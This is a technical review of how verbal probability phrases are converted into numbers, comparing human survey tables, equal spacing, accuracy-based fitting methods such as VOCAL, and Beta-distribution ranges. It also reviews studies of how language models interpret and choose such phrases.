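The average number people give for a phrase is fairly stable across groups. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compared averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others, and found only modest variation for most of them. The main exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, got almost the same medians from physicians, medical students and other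 professionals. The means for seven phrases fell in the same order as in an earlier study, but the numbers were different. Statistical training also makes little difference. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), statisticians and other people gave very similar answers.

Individuals disagree much more than groups do. For Fagen-Ulmschneider's *Perception of Probability Words* (2023), 123 of his social media contacts gave numbers for phrases from an old study of NATO officers, and nearly everyone chose numbers ending in 0 or 5. For *CAPphrase* (2026), Kucharski ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people each compared ten pairs of phrases and gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, for a total of over 150,000 judgements. In *Tidy Tuesday* (2026), Thimons calculated the spread for each phrase.

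| Phrase | Median | Mean | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 9.2% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 19.0% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 40.0% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 57.0% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 72.6% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 85.3% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 94.0% | 90–99% |

Differences of this size matter when a program compares two hypotheses. At the medians, an action that is "likely" under one hypothesis and "unlikely" under another favours the first by 3.75 to 1. Readings of 60% and 30% would give 2 to 1, and readings of 85% and 5% would give 17 to 1.

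The median is a safer choice than the mean for phrases near the ends of the scale. Kucharski suspects that some people misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", so his analysis drops answers more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean. Thimons's table includes every answer, and a few large errors may partly explain why its mean for "highly unlikely" is almost twice the median. The people who took the quiz were also not typical, since they chose to take part, at least 77% speak English as their first language, and many are highly educated.

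Official scales give ranges, which don't always match what readers assume. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski points out that the British definition of "realistic possibility" is 40–50%, below the median answer of 60%. The US intelligence scale defines "likely" as 55–80%, with a midpoint of 67.5%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 809 people what "likely" meant to them, and the average best estimate was 75%.

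Context also affects the number people assign to a phrase. The average for "unlikely" was 22% when the phrase stood alone and 29% in sentences from intelligence reports. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with sentences about climate change, in which "unlikely" averaged 44% and "likely" only 54%. A table based on phrases without context may therefore be wrong for the sentences in a model's prompt.

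A survey may also lack the phrases a researcher needs. Kucharski's 19 phrases don't include "very likely" or "somewhat likely", both of which DeLLMa uses. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several studies into a table of 115 phrases that covers all six of DeLLMa's options. One of those studies used a seven-point scale, which they rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, so some of their "human" values depend on the assumption that the scale's points are equally spaced. Their value for "likely" is 0.655, compared with 0.72 in Lichtenstein and Newman's study and a median of 0.75 in Kucharski's quiz.

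Applying any of these tables to a model requires assuming that it uses the phrases as people do, which researchers have to test separately. Even if it does, the table describes an average person, and the model may be closer to someone at the edge of the human range.

### Dividing the scale evenly

Equal spacing requires no data. With *K* phrases in order, phrase *k* gets the value (*k* − 1)/(*K* − 1), so seven phrases run from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. BIRD's table is close to this, with slightly smaller steps around the middle.

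| Phrase | Equal spacing | Middle of seven equal bands | Human values (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Unlikely | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Somewhat unlikely | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 (for "tossup") |
| Somewhat likely | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Likely | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Very likely | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The method assumes that every step between neighbouring phrases is the same size, but in the human values the step from "somewhat likely" to "likely" is 0.07 and the step from "likely" to "very likely" is 0.20. Equal spacing also puts a gap between synonyms. "Likely" and "probable" both have a median of 75% in Kucharski's quiz, but as neighbours on a seven-phrase list they would be 17 points apart. The values also depend on the length of the list. Removing "neutral" lowers "somewhat likely" from 0.67 to 0.60.

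For a normalised forecast, these differences may hardly matter. GPT-4's climate forecast in the farming example used "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "unlikely". The human values give these phrases probabilities of 52%, 36% and 12%, while equally spaced values for six options give 56%, 33% and 11%.

The ends of the scale are much more dangerous, because a value of 0 means that something is impossible. Suppose a program multiplies scores from step to step, as ordinary sequential Monte Carlo does. Hypothesis A gets "likely" for nine actions in a row and then one "very unlikely". Hypothesis B gets "unlikely" all ten times. With equal spacing, A's score is 0.83⁹ × 0, which is 0, and B's is about 0.00000002. After normalisation B has all the weight, and no later evidence can raise A's score, since any number multiplied by 0 is 0.

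Dividing the scale into seven equal bands and using the middle of each avoids this. With the same ten phrases, A now leads by about 40,000 to 1. A researcher could also keep equal spacing and replace the 0 with a small number, but would then have to decide how small. A single "very unlikely" makes a hypothesis's likelihood ten times lower if the number is 0.01 than if it is 0.1.

A value of 1 causes the same problem as a value of 0, because it gives the opposite outcome a probability of 0. If that outcome occurs, the negative log-likelihood is infinite. Few people mean anything so extreme. *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions*, a survey of science writers, describes how people use even "always" and "certain" for things that happen less than 100% of the time.

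### Printing the number beside the phrase

A prompt can include a number with each phrase. Thought-tracing, for example, offers "very likely (around 90%)" as an option. The researcher then doesn't have to guess what probability the phrase stands for, provided that the number affects the model's choice.

People don't always interpret a phrase as it is officially defined. Wintle and colleagues had 924 people read sentences from US intelligence reports and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. They compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. If someone answers 1–15% for a phrase defined as 5–20%, the overlap is 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

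The average overlap was 32% when people saw no numbers and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets right after the phrase. When the numbers were in a table one click away, the overlap was only 39%, and more than half of that group never opened the table. Even with the range in brackets, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

A model reads its whole prompt, so it can't skip the table. But it has to turn an estimate into a phrase, while these people turned a phrase into an estimate. A direct test would be to change only the label, say from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very likely (around 70%)", and see whether the model starts to choose that option for less probable events. If its choices stay the same, it is using the words rather than the numbers, and the printed numbers are misleading.

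If the model does follow the numbers, the phrases add little. The model is then picking a percentage from a list, with any faults that its stated percentages have. Labels that give a range also don't fully determine the score, since "below 10%" fits 0.09 as well as 0.01.

### Counting how often the model was right

A researcher who has questions with known answers can base each phrase's number on the model's accuracy instead of on what the phrase is supposed to mean. The model answers the questions and attaches a phrase to each answer. The number for a phrase is the share of answers with that phrase that were correct. In this invented example, a model has answered 300 questions.

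| Phrase | Human value | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 120 | 96 | 0.80 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 90 | 63 | 0.70 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| Somewhat likely | 0.59 | 27 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

With the human values, the expected calibration error is 0.13. With the shares in the last column, it is 0, but only because the shares come from these same answers, so a fair test needs new questions.

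The model used "unlikely" three times and was wrong each time, which gives the phrase a value of 0. Three answers are very weak evidence. If such answers were right half the time, all three would still be wrong one time in eight. At the usual 95% level, the data are compatible with any true share of correct answers up to 63%.

If a model uses a phrase for only three answers and all three are wrong, the phrase's value is 0. A common correction adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which raises the value to 1/5. Another adds ten imaginary answers with the model's overall accuracy of 72%, which raises it to 7.2/13, or 0.55. This second correction moves "almost certain" only from 0.80 to 0.79. The number for a rare phrase therefore depends mostly on which correction the researcher chooses.

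Answers marked "likely" were correct slightly more often than those marked "very likely" in this sample, so fitting gives "likely" the higher number. This reversal can change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the phrases. Changing the numbers while keeping the order can fix calibration but can't improve the ranking of answers. Someone who checks the least confident tenth of the answers by hand would check the same ones before and after such a change.

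Reversing the two phrases raises AUROC in the example from 0.613 to 0.627. But the five-point difference in accuracy between them is smaller than the sampling error for groups of 90 and 60 answers, so the improvement may disappear on new questions. A cautious researcher would pool the two phrases and give both 108/150, or 0.72. Isotonic regression, a standard way of fitting values that never decrease along the scale, does this automatically.

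Tian and colleagues tested simple counting in 2023, and Wang, Lam and colleagues tried it on three models in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024). The 2024 study used half of each question set to fit the number for each phrase and the other half to test those numbers. The sets were SciQ, which has science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
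|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 73% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 35% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciQ | 66% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TruthfulQA | 33% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SciQ | 68% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TruthfulQA | 34% | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Counting helped most where the original values were worst, but the phrases still carried little information about individual answers. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, assigning 35% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23, while the phrases with fitted values scored 0.20.

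The method is also limited to a model's confidence in its own answers and to forecasts whose outcomes are now known. It can't supply the scores for thought-tracing, where the model judges how likely an action would be if Priya believed the milk was in her bag. She doesn't believe that, so nobody can count how often the judgement was right.

### VOCAL

Models typically use one phrase at a time, but some answers contain several, and simple counting can't tell which of them deserves the credit. Duan and colleagues designed VOCAL to fit all the phrases together. They ask the model to answer in a conversational tone, using phrases from their list, and then to report which phrases it used. The confidence of an answer is the average of its phrases' values:

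*c* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)/*n*

The program then looks for the values that make the following loss as small as possible on average, where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

loss = −*z* ln *c* − (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *c*)

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and a wrong answer with the same confidence has a loss of 2.30. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, the best value for a phrase with *k* right answers out of *m* would be *k*/*m*, so VOCAL generalises counting.

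Rare phrases are a problem here too, so VOCAL adds a penalty that pulls similar phrases towards each other:

penalty = *γ* × the sum, over pairs of phrases, of *W*ᵢⱼ(*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)²

*W*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two phrases, and *γ*, set to 0.005, controls the strength of the pull. Duan and colleagues measure similarity by the share of 3-grams, or three-part sequences, that two phrases have in common. If these are sequences of letters, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of six, which makes them more similar than "likely" and "very likely", which share four of nine. "Likely" and "probable" share none, so the penalty would pull "likely" towards its opposite but not towards its synonym.

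For each of six question sets, Duan and colleagues trained VOCAL on 300 questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They report only AUROC for most comparisons. The human table did better than guessing in seven of eight settings with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the table's AUROC was 0.41 and VOCAL's was about 0.6.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that answers with more confident phrases were wrong more often. Reversing the order of the human table would have raised the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.59 (1 − 0.41), which is almost all of VOCAL's improvement. VOCAL's gain here may therefore come from little more than reversing the usual order, which an order-preserving correction cannot do.

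Duan and colleagues also compared VOCAL with two scores computed from the token log-probabilities of a single answer. One uses the log-probability of the whole text, and the other, perplexity, uses the average per token.

| Model | Test | VOCAL | Perplexity | Whole-text log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 0.573 | 0.575 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.700 | 0.648 | 0.663 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TriviaQA | 0.645 | 0.619 | 0.627 |
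| Qwen 2.5 72B | SciQ | 0.717 | 0.555 | 0.568 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | GSM-Hard | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.507 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GSM-Hard | 0.715 | 0.567 | 0.520 |

VOCAL had the highest AUROC in five of the six rows, by a wide margin in three of them. But it was trained on 300 marked answers from each test, while the log-probability scores used none. Only VOCAL's prompts included a request for expressions of uncertainty. The result shows that phrases plus marked answers can beat raw log-probabilities from one answer, but not that a researcher without marked answers should prefer phrases. With 100 training questions, VOCAL's AUROC was about 0.52, close to guessing, and it took 500 to reach 0.60.

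Before isotonic regression, VOCAL was slightly less well calibrated than the whole-text log-probability, with an average ECE of 0.131 against 0.124 for GPT-4o on three tests. Part of the reason may be that Duan and colleagues rescaled every method's scores to run from 0 to 1 before measuring ECE. If a method's lowest and highest fitted values were 0.6 and 0.8, this would turn them into 0 and 1. After isotonic regression, VOCAL's ECE was 0.028, the lowest of the seven methods they compared.

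A table fitted to one model's answers to SciQ and applied to another's gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72. A researcher could therefore reuse one model's table to rank another model's answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so the test doesn't show whether the reused numbers would be calibrated.

### What a fitted value describes

VOCAL's table for GPT-4o on SciQ assigns 0.355 to "very likely" and 0.000 to "likely", compared with human values of 0.853 and 0.655. Duan and colleagues conclude that models and people mean different things by these phrases, but the numbers don't support this.

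A fitted value measures how often answers containing a phrase were right. It depends on the probability the model attaches to the phrase, how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right, and which questions led it to use the phrase. If GPT-4o uses "almost certain" for 95% but is overconfident, the fitted value could easily be the 0.677 that VOCAL found. Finding the probability a model attaches to a phrase requires a different experiment, in which a researcher asks the model to translate the phrase into a number.

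In the same table, "because", "can" and "typically" have the same value as "very likely", 0.355, though "because" clearly doesn't express a probability of 36%. These words have values only because they appeared in answers that were right or wrong.

The 0.000 could be the result of the phrase being rare in the training answers. Duan and colleagues chart how often each model used the various phrases, but their table of fitted values gives no counts. Suppose "likely" appeared in just two training answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. Both would be wrong 9% of the time, so one or two such cases in a table of 23 phrases would be unsurprising. Every value in the table is also a multiple of 1/31, which would be strange for a method that can choose any number between 0 and 1. Duan and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it suggests that small counts or a later conversion shaped the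 published values.

The values for GPT-3.5 vary drastically with the question set. On MedQA, which comes from US medical licensing exams, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.003 on MedQA and 0.760 on SciQ. The phrases can hardly have changed meaning for the model between the two tests, so a fitted table is best treated as a description of one model on one kind of question. Any published table should include the number of answers behind each value.

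Even a table with good values cannot correct a phrase that the model misapplied. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered one MedQA question wrongly, but its response used "fairly confident" for itself and "most likely" for its diagnosis. The human table would score that response at 0.81. When asked the same question five times without the request for phrases, the model gave three different answers.

### Giving each phrase a range

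Any single number hides how much people disagree. In a survey of 142 radiologists cited by Wang and colleagues, 7 took "possibly" to mean at most 5%, and 24 took it to mean somewhere between 25% and 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore represent each phrase by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. They choose the parameters so that the curve has the same mean *m* and variance *v* as the survey answers:

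*α* = *m*(*m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1) and *β* = (1 − *m*)(*m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1)

The mean of the curve is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the larger the sum *α* + *β*, the narrower the curve. Applied to Kucharski's data, the formula gives these results:

| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| About even | 0.500 | 0.037 | Beta(90.8, 90.8) |
| Likely | 0.726 | 0.103 | Beta(12.9, 4.9) |
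| Realistic possibility | 0.570 | 0.205 | Beta(2.8, 2.1) |

Wang and colleagues use the curves to spread each answer across several confidence groups when measuring calibration, rather than putting it in just one as is normally done. For example, if "maybe" is Beta(2, 2) and there are five groups of equal width, 30% of an answer marked "maybe" goes to the middle group, 25% to each neighbour and 10% to each end. The measured error then depends less on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups.

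The probability of a single event is the mean, whatever the spread, but the spread matters when a phrase occurs more than once. Suppose a writer calls each of two independent events a "realistic possibility". Using the mean for both gives a 0.57 × 0.57, or 0.32, chance that both happen. But if the writer meant the same number both times and the reader doesn't know which, the reader should add the variance to that product, which gives 0.37. For "likely", adding the variance raises the chance only from 0.53 to 0.54.

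The source of the curves seems to matter more than their width. Wang and colleagues compared curves fitted to Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey with a set of 12 phrases and curves that GPT-4o had written in advance. They also had the models write a new curve for each answer.

| Model | Test | Survey (ECE) | New curve each time (ECE) | GPT-4o's fixed set (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SciQ | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
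| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciQ | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | SciQ | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

GPT-4o's set had the lowest error in every row, including those for Claude and Gemini. But it replaced both the list of phrases and the numbers, so either change could explain the improvement.

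When a phrase is represented by a curve rather than a single number, recalibration can produce a curve that no English phrase matches. If "maybe" is Beta(2, 2), for example, no phrase corresponds to Beta(2, 2.2). Wang and colleagues therefore keep the curves fixed and change the phrases, for example by replacing 30% of a model's uses of "likely" with "maybe". On TruthfulQA this reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.22 to 0.10, while simple counting reached 0.05. The advantage of changing the phrases is that a person can follow the advice. In a study of 2,662 pairs of X-ray and CT reports, the method recommended that radiologists reporting fluid in the lungs write "may" in place of some uses of "present" and "likely".

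*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds its curves from language models' judgements. For each phrase, one model wrote 20 sentences around neutral statements such as "It rains tomorrow." Three small models, with some human ratings in the prompt as a guide, then each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. On a separate set of sentences, the three models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings. However, the width of a curve reflects variation across models and sentences, which may not match disagreement among readers.

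To calibrate an answer, their method moves the mean of its curve and keeps the sum *α* + *β*:

new mean = *σ*(*w* × ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)) + *b*)

The function *σ* converts the result back to a value between 0 and 1, and the method learns *w* and *b* from answers marked right or wrong. As long as *w* is positive, the correction preserves the order of the means. If it lowers the mean for "likely" from 0.73 to 0.60, Beta(12.9, 4.9) becomes Beta(10.7, 7.1). Yeh and colleagues keep the sum of the two parameters at 17.8 because right and wrong answers can show that a phrase was too confident, but not how much readers should disagree about it. The program then finds the five phrases whose curves are closest to the new one, and a model uses them to rewrite the answer.

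This reduced calibration error by 38% to 43% on three question sets when the starting curve came from the wording of the original answer, and by 45% to 59% when it came from the agreement among 20 sampled answers. The three models that had scored the phrases also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, so these results reflect how those models interpret the new wording, and human readers might judge it differently.

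## Whether models use the phrases as people do

Relying on a table of human values means assuming that models use the phrases as people do. The values that Duan and colleagues fitted with VOCAL can't be used to test this assumption, but other researchers have tested it directly. Some gave models a phrase and asked for a number. Others gave models numerical data and asked for a phrase, which is closer to what thought-tracing and DeLLMa require. One team had models choose between bets and inferred the numbers from those choices.

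### Asking for a number

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from small ones with public weights, such as Mistral 7B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The 11 words and phrases tested ranged from "impossible" to "certain". They prompted each model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that "the event described by the word" would happen, without putting the word in a sentence. The prompt defined 0, 50 and 100, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model answered ten times for each phrase. The human values were the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies.

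The models put the phrases in the same order as people did. Their ratings of "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost exactly right, and they rated most other phrases somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

That gap is hard to interpret. People split into two groups over "possible", one answering near zero and the other near 50, so an average of 37 describes few of them. A model that answers 50 agrees with one of the groups. Human averages also vary between studies. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which reviews how people use such words, gives an average of 42% and a range of 17% to 89%. A more recent survey, described below, gives 60%. The models' 51 falls between these figures, so it is safest to leave "possible" off the list of options.

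### Opposite phrases

Petridis and colleagues also added up the ratings within each of four pairs of opposites. Ratings that mirror each other, such as 80 for "likely" and 20 for "unlikely", add up to 100. The last column below is half the difference between the models' total and people's total, which is how much higher the models rated the phrases in that pair, on average, than people did.

| Pair | Models' total | People's total | Average difference per phrase |
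|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 | 1.4 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 | 5.4 |

The ratings for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 4.3 points less than 100 for the models and 15 points less for people. Filling in the lower half of a table by subtracting the upper half from 100 would therefore fit these models better than it fits people. The total varied across models, though, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so it probably exceeds 100 for some of them.

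Differences of this size change a calculation modestly. If a model rates "likely" at 75 and "unlikely" at 20, and people rate them at 70 and 15, the odds between two hypotheses are 3.75 to 1 with the model's values and 4.7 to 1 with people's.

The models may have raised negative phrases more than positive ones. The extra rise averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, but the median was 0.9 and the result was of borderline statistical significance. Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

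### Asking for an explanation

In a second version of the test, the models had to give a number and explain it in three or four sentences. For most models and phrases, the ten answers varied less than before. The answers were still too high on average, and those of some small models, including Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, were even further from the human values for "possible" and "probable".

Asking for a reason can reduce the spread in a model's answers without removing their bias. Suppose people rate a phrase at 20 and a model's answers range from 20 to 30, with an average of 25. If asking for a reason makes the model answer 25 every time, the spread disappears but the answer is still 5 points too high. Averaging many runs also can't remove an error that all the runs share. The models' answers also differed more from one another when the models had to give reasons, which makes a single table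 fit them less well.

Explanations may have done so little to correct the numbers partly because the prompt lists the number before the reason. A model that follows this order without hidden reasoning writes its number before explaining it, so the explanation cannot change the number. Asking for the reason first would better test whether reasoning helps.

Asking for a reason caused new errors in two models. GPT-5.4 nano usually gave "impossible" a probability near zero, but in some runs it answered 50% on the grounds that it had no other context, and in at least one it read the scale backwards and answered 90%. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b sometimes answered a different question. When asked about "almost certain", it estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing and answered 1%. A program that collected only the numbers would have recorded that 1% as the model's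 value for "almost certain".

Answers from several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied more for "possible" when the models had to explain them, though they hardly varied for other phrases. The models may have switched between the two meanings that people give the word. Petridis and colleagues did not test whether the answers formed two groups, and ten answers per model would be too few to show this clearly.

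### The round-trip test

A model can interpret "likely" as people do and still use the word for the wrong numbers. To check this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number and asked for a phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the round-trip error is 3. They repeated this five times for each of 30 numbers sampled between 0 and 100, for 150 trials per model.

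If the correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a model that answers at random has an average error of 33.3, and one that always answers 50 has an average error of 25. A model with an average error near 25 therefore does no better than one that gives the same answer to every question.

Even a perfectly consistent model will have some error, because it has a limited number of phrases. Suppose a model only ever returns *k* different numbers. The best it can do is to divide the scale into *k* equal bands and answer with the middle of each. A band is 100/*k* wide, and the average distance from a point in the band to its middle is a quarter of the width:

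lowest possible average error = (100/*k*)/4 = 25/*k*

With four numbers, for example, the lowest possible error is 6.25. The table gives this minimum for ten of the 19 models, along with the error each one made.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Floor | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
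| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

The best models did very well. GPT-5.5, choosing its own words, lost about as much information as a perfectly consistent model would lose with DeLLMa's six phrases, a list length for which the floor is 4.17.

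The floor is less useful for erratic models. A model that gives "likely" a different number each time returns more numbers and so gets a lower floor without being more precise. Gemma 4 8B returned 20 different numbers, but it chose about three different phrases in every five attempts at the same number.

Four small models had errors above 25. This doesn't show that they are worse than a constant answer, because with only 30 sampled numbers, a model that always answered 50 could easily have had an error of 22 or 28. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an error as low as the real one. Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano clearly did better than their shuffled answers, Llama 3 8B's result was borderline, and Mistral 7B's was indistinguishable from chance.

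Within a family, smaller models seem to have larger errors. The error was 4.63 for GPT-5, 8.98 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.77 for GPT-5.4 nano. It was 7.61 for Gemma 4 26B and 20.69 for the 8B version. A table that works for a large model may therefore fail if a researcher switches to a smaller one in the same family to save money. Repeating the round-trip test on the smaller model takes 300 short calls.

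A low round-trip error shows only that a model uses the phrases consistently. A model that used "unlikely" for 80% and read it back as 80% would have no error, but a table of the numbers people assign to the phrases would convert its answers to the wrong numbers. The researcher therefore also has to compare the model's numbers with the table.

### Choosing a phrase for a number

A model that picks a verbal likelihood option turns an estimate into a phrase. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this conversion in nine language models. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities of the kind a flood model or a cancer model might produce, scattered around one value. The language model had to describe how likely the event was with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

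GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same value. On average, the value was 0.08 away from the middle of the range that experts assign to the chosen phrase, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for most of the other models. An error of 0.3 turns an even chance into something close to "very likely". Only four of the nine models used all seven phrases at least once. Stating the central value in the prompt did not improve the choices, so the weaker models went wrong in matching words to numbers rather than in summarising the data.

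Studies also disagree about the direction of the errors. Petridis and colleagues found that models give phrases higher numbers than people do, and warn that readers will therefore underestimate what a model means by "unlikely". For example, if a model interprets "unlikely" as 25% and uses it that way, people who interpret it as 20% will underestimate the probability. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models tend to choose phrases that overstate the likelihood, though for GPT-5.4 this bias was only 0.01. The two studies used different human standards and mostly different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Until someone tests both how models interpret phrases and how they choose them, using the same models and human standard, researchers shouldn't assume that a table made by asking a model to translate phrases into numbers will also fit the phrases it chooses.

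GPT-4 had similar trouble in an earlier experiment. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) gave the model 20 measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked how likely the next one was to fall in a certain range. In one example, 12 of the 20 heights (60%) were below 99, so the right choice for "below 99" was "maybe", which they defined as 41% to 61%. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of their metrics but scored well below perfect.

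One of those measures was whether the phrases moved in the right direction as the range grew or shrank. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly, but only because it often gave the same phrase every time, which the measure allowed. When Tang and colleagues required the phrase to change whenever the correct option changed, the score fell steeply. Telling GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing significantly improved only the share of choices that matched the true proportion, but that measure matters most to anyone who plans to convert the phrases into numbers.

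Even one model may need different tables for converting phrases to probabilities on different sets of questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the confidence behind each phrase that 13 models used by checking whether repeated answers contradicted the original. A model's average for each phrase differed from its estimated confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other sets. The ranking of phrases by confidence seemed fairly stable across sets, but much of this stability came from including sentences that expressed no doubt. Without them, the average rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

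### When the model has its own opinion

Petridis and colleagues asked about phrases on their own. In practice, a phrase is attached to a claim, which the model may already treat as true or false. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects the number the model assigns to the phrase.

In the first part of one study, 94 people and ten models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, read sentences containing claims that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and estimated how probable Maria thought the claim was. The sentences covered 14 phrases. Each answer's score was the share of people who gave the same number for that phrase. Always choosing the most popular number would have scored 27.6%. Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%, compared with 17.6% for the average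 person. These two models did better than individuals because their answers clustered around the most common human value, whereas people disagreed with one another. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1% and 8.1%.

Belem and colleagues then used general-knowledge claims, half true and half false. The number given for "likely" should be the same whether Maria thinks it is likely that the capital of Peru is Lima or that it is some other city. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the claim was false, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the models' gap reached 49.5 points.

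The same bias appeared when Belem and colleagues tried 400 more claims, taken from school science questions. The gap between true and false claims ranged from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B, and only Gemma 2B showed no significant difference. The bias remained when they sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of 0, with gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

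Averaging ratings across true and false claims can hide this bias, because ratings that are too high for one group can cancel ratings that are too low for the other. GPT-4's average rating for each phrase was slightly closer to the human value with general-knowledge claims than with uncheckable ones. To find the bias, a researcher has to look at true and false claims separately.

Differences between how models and people use these phrases matter whenever a program uses a model to turn someone else's words into a probability. Suppose a forecaster writes that it is "possible" that a supplier will miss a deadline, meaning 50%. A model whose own forecast is 10% might read the word as 20%. If the program averages the model's reading with its forecast, it gets 15% instead of 30%, because it has counted the model's forecast twice and given the forecaster's very little weight.

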